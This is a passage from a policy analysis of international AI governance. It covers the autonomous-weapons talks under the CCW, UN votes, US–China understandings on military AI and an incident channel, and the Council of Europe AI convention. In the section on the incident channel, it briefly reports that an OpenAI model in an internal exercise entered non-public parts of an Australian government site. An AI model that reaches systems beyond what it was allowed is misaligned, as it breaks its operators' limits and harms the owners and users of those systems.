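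This argument relies heavily on the duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A state that did this honestly would reject an autonomous weapon that could not tell soldiers from civilians, even without a new treaty.

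But the United States, India and Türkiye have not joined that protocol. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and lawyers disagree about whether customary international law requires every state to do so. States also judge their own weapons and need not publish the results, so a rival has little way of knowing whether a review took place. A software update can also change how a weapon picks its targets after lawyers have approved it. The December draft called for a new review after any significant modification. France listed this among the elements missing in September, and the United States said the group needed more time on it.

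The ICRC replies that the experts only restated general principles and could not agree on what to prohibit or restrict. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people, bans those whose behaviour users cannot predict, and restricts the rest. The argument that existing law is enough is fairly good against the ban on unpredictable weapons, because the law already forbids weapons whose effects an army cannot limit. A specific ban would mainly stop each state's own reviewers from deciding which weapons are too unpredictable. The argument fails against the ban on weapons that target people, because humanitarian law allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, and a machine that hunted them accurately might be legal. Banning such machines would require new law, and whether to adopt it is largely an ethical question that weapons reviews cannot settle.

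Austria also warned that, without agreed rules, states would develop a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and two armies could each regard the other as breaking the law. This would be a reason to agree on rules even if existing law fully covered autonomous weapons.

### The November decision

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on new weapons, had proposed a two-year negotiation (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish in one year.

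| | Result | Timetable | Formal meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Peru | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding text more easily as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification.

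Peru's plan had majority support early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how that support gave way to disputes over wording. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". Supporters gave up the protocol during Friday night, and at about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

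Under the decision, the expert group has two years to draft an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to set out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group will meet for ten days in 2027 and ten in 2028, then report to the CCW's annual meeting. The report, which also requires consensus, is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference endorsed the elements that the experts had agreed on in September.

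The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", according to the legal news service Jurist. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. The group's task used to be a list of elements and is now the instrument itself, which supports the Swiss view. But the verb "elaborate" is not new to the group's task, since the parties had already told it in 2021 to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the group's report (GGE on LAWS, 2022).

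### Where the five powers stood

At the September preparatory meeting, the United States asked for a multi-year mandate, with more sessions and subgroups on legal and technical questions. The UK wanted a way forward that could "command broad support" and did not ask for treaty negotiations. Its position had been close to the American one since at least 2023, when it joined the United States and five other countries in proposing draft articles that clarified how existing law applies.

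EU members took different positions. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belonged to the group that wanted a protocol within a year. France said the next mandate could be for negotiation, but that it would work towards any mandate that all could accept. Germany joined France, Belgium and Singapore in a working paper that, according to Panama, raised the option of using Article 8 of the CCW. Article 8 allows a majority to call a negotiating conference.

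China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature" and regards the CCW as the most appropriate forum. In September China asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate". A working paper it submitted in 2022 described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout the task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in their effects and able to learn beyond what people expect. Few armies would want a weapon with all of those features, so China could support a ban in principle while continuing to develop most of the systems that the ICRC worries about.

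India asked for more time to deliberate. It said that a future framework should not "impede legitimate research, development and peaceful use" or stigmatise new technology, and it opposed any parallel rules outside the CCW. It also said that states "inhabit different security realities". India has disputed borders with China and Pakistan, though it named neither.

### Votes in the General Assembly

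The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show where states stand when none has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, votes on drafts before the full Assembly (the plenary) does. The resolutions are not binding. The table lists vote totals from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) and other published results, along with the positions of the five. "Not opposed" means that a state voted yes, abstained or missed the vote.

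| Vote | Yes–no–abstained | US | UK | China | India | EU members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 committee | 164–5–8 | Yes | Yes | Abstained | No | Yes |
| 2023 plenary | 152–4–11 | Yes | Yes | Abstained | No | Yes |
| 2024 committee | 161–3–13 | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed |
| 2024 plenary | 166–3–15 | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed |
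| 2025 committee | 156–5–8 | No | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed |
| 2025 plenary | 164–6–7 | No | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed |
| 2026 committee | 163–5–9 | No | Not opposed | Abstained | Not opposed | Not opposed |

Russia voted against the resolution every time. In 2023 it said the resolution was meant to undermine the expert group by moving discussion of autonomous weapons to the wider UN.

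The most striking change was in the American vote, which was yes in 2023, under Joe Biden, and no from 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office. Neither administration, however, was willing to begin negotiating a treaty. When the United States voted yes, it explained that a report by the UN secretary-general could help the expert group, but in the same speech it said that the time was "not right" to negotiate a binding instrument and that it would not support a parallel process. The change of president probably affected the vote, but the resolutions had also become more demanding by 2025. The 2023 text asked for a report, while the 2025 one called on the CCW to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations", in the words of Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The 2026 text called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations".

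India's objection to parallel rules might explain why it opposed the 2023 resolution but not the later ones, which sent the matter back to the CCW. The objection does not explain India's position in 2024 well, because India did not oppose that year's resolution either, even though it set up talks in New York. China's abstention in 2026 is consistent with its position that a treaty should come later.

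### How much competition explains

The five said little about an AI race in their explanations. The United States cited flexibility and possible benefits to civilians, reasons that would apply whatever China did. If it mainly feared falling behind, it should be interested in a protocol that also bound China, and China says it would eventually accept one. The United States has shown no sign of testing that offer, though it might reasonably think the offer worthless, given the kind of weapon China has proposed to ban.

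Governments that feared cheating would presumably demand inspections. The December draft does not provide for any, and in September the United States proposed only voluntary exchanges about how states carry out their obligations. Perhaps governments have concluded that verification is hopeless. A software update could let a drone that a pilot steered in the morning attack by itself in the afternoon, without changing its appearance. Even so, a government that wanted a limit but distrusted its rivals would probably put more effort into verification.

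An AI race also does not easily explain which five states voted no in 2026: the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China, the second AI power, abstained, while Belarus and North Korea are far behind the leading AI developers. Involvement in recent wars fits the list better, since states rarely give up a weapon that they are using or may soon need. Russia is fighting in Ukraine, where Stop Killer Robots notes that autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield. North Korea has sent troops to help Russia, and Belarus let Russia invade from its territory. The United States and Israel have both used military AI in recent conflicts.

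Military doctrine explains part of the American position, since the 2012 policy already accepted autonomous weapons under human judgement. Russia's position is partly procedural, and some of what looks like resistance to AI limits is resistance to the forum's ordinary business. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the November conference, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They also did not formally review the CCW and its existing protocols, most of which have nothing to do with AI. The previous year's meeting of the parties had lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

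A majority left Geneva without a mandate to negotiate because the talks required consensus, and the United States and Russia blocked it. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States and Russia could have let the others negotiate and stayed out, since a protocol would have bound only the states that joined it. They may have expected a treaty to affect them anyway, by making the weapons disreputable or by limiting what their allies could do alongside them.

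An older form of rivalry, the wish not to lack a weapon that an enemy has, probably influences all of these governments. The race for frontier AI adds little to the explanation of their positions in the talks.

### A treaty without the holdouts

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as opponents of landmines did thirty years ago. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, which they finished in 1997. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia, China and India did not, even though there was no race to build better landmines.

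In the First Committee in 2023, India supported the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines but cited the legitimate defence needs of states with long borders. It is, however, a party to the CCW's weaker mine protocol, and said it had stopped producing undetectable mines, as the protocol requires. The United States, Russia and China have also joined the protocol. The separate treaty set a much stronger rule for its members, but the CCW's modest rule reached the major military powers.

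The ban also shows that rivalry can lead states to abandon a commitment they have already made. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all members of the EU, had accepted the ban although Russia had not. They left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the increased threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would again bind these countries but not their neighbour. 日本時事新聞 makes the same argument about Japan, which would be bound by a protocol that did not cover the weapons of China, Russia and North Korea.

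The mine ban may even be too encouraging a precedent. Many officers doubted that anti-personnel mines were worth the harm they did, whereas armies expect autonomy to become more useful. Mines are also easier to verify, because inspectors can find and count them. A treaty could still give its members a common definition and standard for control, and it might discourage companies and allies from helping states that do not join. It would not settle what the United States, China and Russia may do to one another. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen the divisions.

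Article 8 of the CCW allows negotiations to begin without consensus. If a state proposes a protocol and a majority of the parties (now at least 65) agree, the UN secretary-general must convene a conference open to all states. The 66 parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the experts' text would be just enough. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol "in the same manner" as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia or the United States could therefore attend and argue that it still had a veto.

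## US–China understandings on military AI and AI incidents

Direct talks between the United States and China require no other state's consent, so they avoid the vetoes that slowed the weapons negotiations in Geneva. Since 2024 the two countries' leaders have reached some understanding about AI at four meetings. None of these understandings is binding, and the two governments did not issue a joint text on AI at any of the meetings.

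| Meeting | What they agreed about AI | Form | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Similar passages in separate summaries | Both governments |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold a government dialogue | Officials' remarks | China's foreign ministry |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Separate lists of results | Both governments |
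| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People take part in military decisions, according to the US treasury secretary | A television interview | Neither government |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in 2023, US and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) recounts. In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

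The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries remain free to use AI to watch for incoming missiles, choose targets or draft the options that a president sees, and those uses may matter more. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, correctly judged that a satellite system's report of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. A leader who had ten minutes to act on an AI system's warning, and no independent way to check it, would still control the decision in the sense of the Lima statement.

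The United States gave up nothing in Lima, because its 2022 nuclear policy already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. That promise is broader than the Lima statement because it also covers the information that reaches the president. The statement mattered more to Washington as a commitment from China, which publishes little about how it commands its nuclear forces.

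A year later, in December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 on the risks of building AI into the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. The resolution urges nuclear-armed states to keep human control over those systems. More than 110 states voted for it, and the United States and Russia voted against it. Most of the other nuclear-armed states, which include the UK, China and India, opposed it or abstained. Among EU members, Austria and Ireland supported it and France did not.

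The United States had already made many of the commitments in the resolution, both in its own policy and in a 2022 joint paper with the UK and France, so fear of falling behind in AI is a poor explanation for its vote. Nuclear powers often reject texts in which a majority of states without nuclear weapons tells them how to handle theirs. The resolution is also broader than the Lima statement, since it covers the whole nuclear command system and not just the decision to use nuclear weapons.

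### How the talks restarted

The dialogue lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Fudan University notes that a second round never reached the agenda. Military contacts recovered sooner. In November 2025, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced that the two militaries would set up channels to "de-conflict and de-escalate" any problems, according to Charter 97's *U.S. And China To Open Military-to-military Communication Channels* (2025).

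AI returned to the agenda at the Beijing summit of May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" of best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. In treaty law, a protocol is usually a binding instrument, like those attached to the CCW. Bessent seems to have meant something looser, and China's list of results from the next summit includes nothing by that name.

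The White House's account of the Beijing meeting, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists aircraft orders, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. An analyst quoted by the risk-data company Kharon said there was no joint statement. The official confirmation came from Beijing on 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

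Part of the momentum came from Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the American company Anthropic had released only to a limited group. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first treated Mythos as hype, or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They then began to worry that American firms could build powerful cyber tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Lee thinks this gave China an incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication, though China also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead.

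Bessent attributed American willingness to the same gap, saying the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". If both explanations are right, rivalry helped to start these talks. But neither government had to accept a limit in order to talk.

In September, shortly before Xi visited Washington, US and Chinese officials held what China's Ministry of Commerce called the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* noted that the United States planned to put Bessent in charge of its side. Including AI in the trade talks means that a senior minister leads the discussions and that they take place regularly. However, the dialogue's survival may also depend on the trade truce, which runs only until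 10 January 2027.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. The White House then published a fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and China published its own list, reproduced in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | China |
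|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

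The two accounts agree on most of the substance. Both report only that the governments agreed to set up the incident channel, so neither shows that it was working in September.

The difference in vocabulary could give a government an excuse not to report an embarrassing accident. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and the White House said that Xi had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's list uses "AI" throughout. Most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a government could say that the system involved was an ordinary one and outside a channel for "SI incidents". Treaty negotiators deal with this problem by defining the term once in a text that both sides sign.

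Bessent expected the next talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced models and human authority over consequential decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The two armed forces separately promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but they had still not finished it almost a year after Hegseth's announcement. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, was more positive, telling the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

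### What the incident channel lacks

Bessent has described the channel as a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes found that public statements do not specify what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or how either side should respond to a warning.

Each of these would matter if an American company's AI model accidentally entered non-public parts of a Chinese ministry's site. A similar accident happened in Australia in June 2026, when one of OpenAI's models, during an internal exercise, entered non-public parts of a government site for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

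- **Threshold.** American officials might consider the intrusion too minor to report, since the model took no personal data. Chinese officials who found it in their logs might see an American cyberattack.
- **Staffing.** OpenAI would probably know before the US government did. Someone would have to decide whether the company calls the Treasury, the Pentagon or another agency, and who in Beijing answers at three in the morning.
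- **Duties.** After a warning, China might expect the company to shut the model down and hand over its records. The United States might expect China not to retaliate while engineers investigated. Neither has publicly promised anything of the kind.

Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Governments may have agreed on procedures that they do not publish, which could explain part of the gap. But a company that has to report an incident also needs to know the rules.

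States have written such rules before. The Soviet Union did not disclose the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Five months after the accident, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires the state where an accident happened to report its time, place and nature if the release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's safety. Each party must also name a contact point available at all times. The United States, the UK, China and India are parties, and so is Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community. All five powers have therefore accepted a binding duty to report accidents in a sensitive technology.

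An equivalent for AI would be harder to write. Radiation can be measured, and it crosses borders even if nobody admits to releasing it. An AI incident may leave only log files, which can reveal what a model can do and how its developer failed to contain it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that give away no sensitive details, but warns that distrust could delay even those.

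### The November dialogue and the Shenzhen meeting

There is no public sign that officials held a separate AI dialogue in November. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no date for one. Two days later, Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Yonhap had suggested in September that this meeting might be the promised "exchange". If so, the two countries kept their promise, though the conversation also covered trade and Taiwan.

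It produced no published programme for AI. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On 20 November Bessent went further on CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) records three descriptions of the understanding, and they differ in scope:

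1. Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
2. SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
3. No "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

Bessent's words about "any military decisions" might rule out a drone that finds and attacks a tank by itself after an officer has launched it, because the machine chose the target. The version about launching major operations would allow it, since a person ordered the operation. The United States much more likely meant this narrower version. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a mandate to negotiate prohibitions on autonomous weapons, and a promise of human involvement in every military decision would have gone further than many of the proposals they opposed.

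China's account does not confirm any of the three. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". His statement is compatible with what Bessent described, but it expresses only his own view of what should happen and does not mention military decisions. In May, Beijing confirmed the dialogue within days of Bessent's announcement, but it has not publicly confirmed the military understanding.

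No document has appeared either. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The leaders could have put something in writing on the day they met, when they issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Reuters describes the declaration's pledges on nuclear risks, UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials, none of which concerns military AI.

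Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, but the United States would have no agreed text to cite if China deployed a weapon that US officials considered too autonomous. A Chinese diplomat could deny that Xi had promised anything beyond the general principle in the Chinese summary.

### Changing views of the danger

Trump's position on AI guardrails shifted during 2026. In May he said that he and Xi had talked about possibly working together on them. In September, after prominent technology executives called for stricter regulation of frontier AI, he dismissed fears for human survival as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China in the AI race, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Chinese officials and state-backed media attacked warnings by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as fearmongering designed to help the United States. Within weeks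 the two governments nevertheless agreed on a dialogue, and by November Trump was describing guardrails as good.

China's leaders softened their tone as well. In September Xi told Trump that the two countries could keep talking about AI and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports. By the Shenzhen meeting, according to Xinhua, Xi was also speaking of keeping AI itself under human control, which is a separate concern from people misusing it.

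These remarks do not commit China to any limit, but they are some evidence that Xi sees a danger to both countries. They also suit China's interests, because a country that is behind in computing power could gain from persuading the country ahead to slow down. An offer by China to restrict its own most advanced models would be stronger evidence.

### Easy promises or first steps

A sceptic would say that the two governments agree only where they give up little by agreeing. Neither has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war or a major offensive. A general would lose authority, and the other side would gain nothing from leaving the decision to software. Bessent came close to saying this when he insisted that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. His government had tightened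 restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met, and it made no concession that would have reduced the American advantage.

The incident channel partly fits this view. States give up almost nothing by setting up a line, but reporting an accident reveals weaknesses, and nobody has spelled out the duty to report.

The more hopeful interpretation is that modest agreements create habits and procedures that later treaties can use. The history of crisis hotlines gives this some support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline, a teleprinter circuit with a radio backup, in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed a memorandum requiring each government to keep the line working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. In August they signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

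That timing proves little, because negotiations on a test ban had begun in 1958 and the missile crisis probably encouraged both agreements. The later history is more informative. In 1971, eight years after agreeing to set up the telegraph line, the two powers signed an agreement to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could risk war. The side whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. In September 1987 they agreed to set up permanent centres for exchanging information about nuclear risks. That December they signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles, with the required notifications to be sent through the centres. A communication channel had become part of how arms control was carried out, though the two leaders made the decision to give up the missiles.

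Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a much worse record. The two governments set up a line between their leaders in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. When an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials could not get an answer from their Chinese counterparts for hours. In August 2022 China cancelled several military contacts because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The hotlines have not led to a treaty limiting either country's weapons.

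China has often treated crisis communication as a favour it can withdraw, whereas the Soviet Union usually treated it as something both sides needed despite their disagreements. An AI channel would be especially vulnerable to being withdrawn, since an incident might happen during a dispute over Taiwan or chips, when Beijing would be least inclined to respond.

India and Pakistan, nuclear rivals that have fought each other, offer a comparison with the United States and China. Their military operations chiefs have long had a hotline and used it in May 2025 to agree to end four days of fighting. The two countries have also made binding agreements not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, to give notice of ballistic missile tests and to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. They have never agreed to limit the size of their arsenals.

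Hotlines therefore seem to help with agreements about communication and can support a treaty that leaders already want, but there is little evidence that they make leaders want one. For AI, a realistic next step would be a short written agreement that defines a reportable incident, names the offices responsible and sets out what each side must do in the first few hours. Because it would not limit what either country could build, fear of losing the AI race would be a weak reason to refuse it.

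## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Unlike the understandings between Washington and Beijing, it has an agreed text, with 36 articles, but it is not yet in force. The United States, the UK and the EU have signed it. China and India took no part in writing it, so it mostly shows what friendly competitors will accept from one another.

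### Who wrote it

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg. It is separate from the EU and has 46 member states, including the UK and all 27 EU members. Its committees began studying an AI treaty in 2019 and started drafting one in 2022. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the official commentary on the treaty, the organisation opened the talks to the EU and to interested outside states "sharing the values and aims of the Council of Europe". Eleven such states took part, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers.

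The United States and the European Commission, which represented the EU, dominated the negotiations, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study by the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin. Governments began signing the convention in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

### What a party must do

The convention places duties on states, which must then deal with companies and officials through their own law. The text that the Council of Europe (2024) published requires each party to have measures of five main kinds:

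- **Principles.** AI systems should respect dignity, equality and privacy, and be transparent, accountable and reliable.
- **Remedies.** Where a system could significantly affect human rights, people must be able to complain and must have enough information to contest its decisions.
- **Risk management.** The state must provide for identifying, documenting and reducing risks, with testing before first use "where appropriate".
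- **Bans.** The state must assess whether any use of AI is so incompatible with human rights or democracy that it needs a ban or a moratorium.
- **Oversight.** At least one independent domestic body must check that the state is meeting these duties.

Most of these articles require a state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that thinks its existing laws are adequate can leave them unchanged. According to the commentary, the convention creates no new human rights, and a state may carry out its duties through non-binding administrative guidance.

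International monitoring is light. Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference has no fixed timetable, and its recommendations are not binding. If two parties disagree about the convention, they must try to settle the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, but neither can force the other into court. GPPi (2026) notes that the convention lacks a clearly defined process for independently reviewing what states do.

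### Companies, security and defence

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state must address the risks, either by applying the convention's duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen, and can change its declaration at any time. Under the commentary, voluntary measures are acceptable and new legislation is not always necessary.

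A party also need not apply the convention to AI that protects its national security interests, although other international law still applies. The convention covers ordinary police use of AI unless national security is at stake.

The convention entirely excludes national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. The convention would therefore not cover a laboratory's new model, however powerful, until the laboratory released it or tested it on the public.

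### How the text changed

In December 2023 the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft with rival proposals still in brackets. The final text is weaker on most of the disputed points, though it adds a duty to report.

| Subject | December 2023 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Three options, two of which put companies within the general scope | Each state declares how it will deal with companies |
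| National security | In three of four options, an exemption for "essential" interests, if the state obeyed international law | An exemption for security interests, "with the understanding" that the state obeys international law |
| Bans | A duty to set up mechanisms for a ban or moratorium | A duty to assess whether one is needed |
| Whistleblowers | A proposed article to protect them | No article, though the commentary suggests protection as an option |
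| Health and environment | A proposed duty to preserve them | A mention in the preamble |
| Reports by states | No duty to report | A report within two years, then periodically |

The change from "if" to "with the understanding" may matter. Under the earlier wording, a security agency that ran an unlawful surveillance programme would have lost the exemption and broken the AI convention as well as other human rights law. Under the final wording, the state can argue that the exemption still holds and that only the other law applies.

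The draft did not name the governments behind each option, but press and legal reports identified those behind the change on companies. *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*, a June 2023 Euractiv report, described an American proposal to cover only AI used "by or on behalf of the Party" and let each state choose whether to add its companies. It noted that this would spare a government the embarrassment of publicly opting out. The EU wanted companies covered unless a state excluded them.

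The two sides were deadlocked in January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. Commentators still disagree about who won. GPPi describes the final clause as an opt-in, while The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls it an opt-out. The clause has no default, since every party must choose, but a government that does not want to regulate its companies gets most of what the United States asked for.

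### Why the duties became weaker

Competition with China is a poor explanation for the American position on the convention. The treaty sets no cap on computing power, barely regulates laboratory research and excludes defence. It would hardly slow an American developer, so a government worried about losing its lead had little reason to fight over it.

The American position also follows a practice that predates competition over AI. When the United States ratified the UN convention against racial discrimination in 1994, it added a reservation refusing any duty to regulate private conduct beyond what its own constitution and laws required. The AI convention forbids almost all reservations, so a government with the same objection had to have it addressed in the text itself.

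Constitutional limits are at most part of the explanation. The US constitution does not stop Congress from regulating private employers, and federal law has banned discrimination in hiring since 1964. The limits do help explain another clause, which the 2023 draft had left "to be drafted". It lets a federal state accept the convention subject to the division of powers between its central government and its regions, and is the only reservation permitted. The Council of Europe says in its commentary that the aim was to let as many states as possible join. The clause suits the United States, where much regulation belongs to the 50 states, but it is also open to other federal countries, such as Canada and Switzerland.

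The Europeans gave way because they wanted to keep the United States involved. They wanted American support because the leading AI companies are American, according to the National Law Review, but feared that exempting those companies would fundamentally weaken the treaty. GPPi calls the compromises on companies and national security "politically necessary" for broad participation.

The negotiators competed to some extent over whose rules would spread. Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* says that the EU wanted the convention aligned as closely as possible with its AI Act. If it had succeeded, American companies might have faced something like European regulation at home. That would have given the United States a commercial reason to resist, which fits the threat not to sign. But the American proposal could equally have come from the long-standing reluctance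 to let human rights treaties cover private conduct.

The convention's exclusions for national security and defence probably had reasons beyond a concession to the United States. The EU's AI Act also excludes both. The convention's sentence on defence comes almost word for word from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which puts defence outside the organisation's work.

### A hiring model that discriminates

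Suppose a supermarket chain in a state that is party to the convention uses a model to rank job applicants. The model has learned from past decisions to mark down people with career gaps, and it rejects women more often than equally qualified men. The commentary lists recruitment among the uses of AI that states should consider.

Because the chain is a private employer, how the convention applies to it depends on the state's declaration. The convention would apply in full to a ministry, or to a contractor recruiting for one.

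Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's duties to private companies. A state that does so must have measures against discrimination by the companies' AI systems and a process for finding and reducing the risk. A woman whom an AI system rejected must be able to complain to an authority and have enough information to contest the decision. An existing equality law and commission might satisfy most of these requirements.

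Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". A state that does this might rely on a voluntary code for recruiters, provided that the code really addressed the risk. The state would still have to meet its existing human rights obligations, but these differ from state to state. The UN convention on discrimination against women, for example, requires its parties to act against discrimination by "any person, organization or enterprise". Ukraine is a party to it, but the United States is not.

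Even Norway's choice leaves a lot open:

- **Whether she finds out.** States must try to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. An applicant who only fills in a form may never interact with the model that ranks her. The duty to give affected people information applies "where appropriate and applicable".
- **What counts as discrimination.** The convention sets no limit on the gap between men's and women's rejection rates. The state also decides whether the model's effect on human rights is significant enough for the rules on remedies to apply.
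- **What happens to the company.** The convention does not prescribe a fine, compensation or withdrawal of the model.
- **What happens if the state does nothing.** Another party could raise the matter at the conference, which could issue a recommendation. The woman could not bring a case under the convention to an international court. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states under a different treaty.

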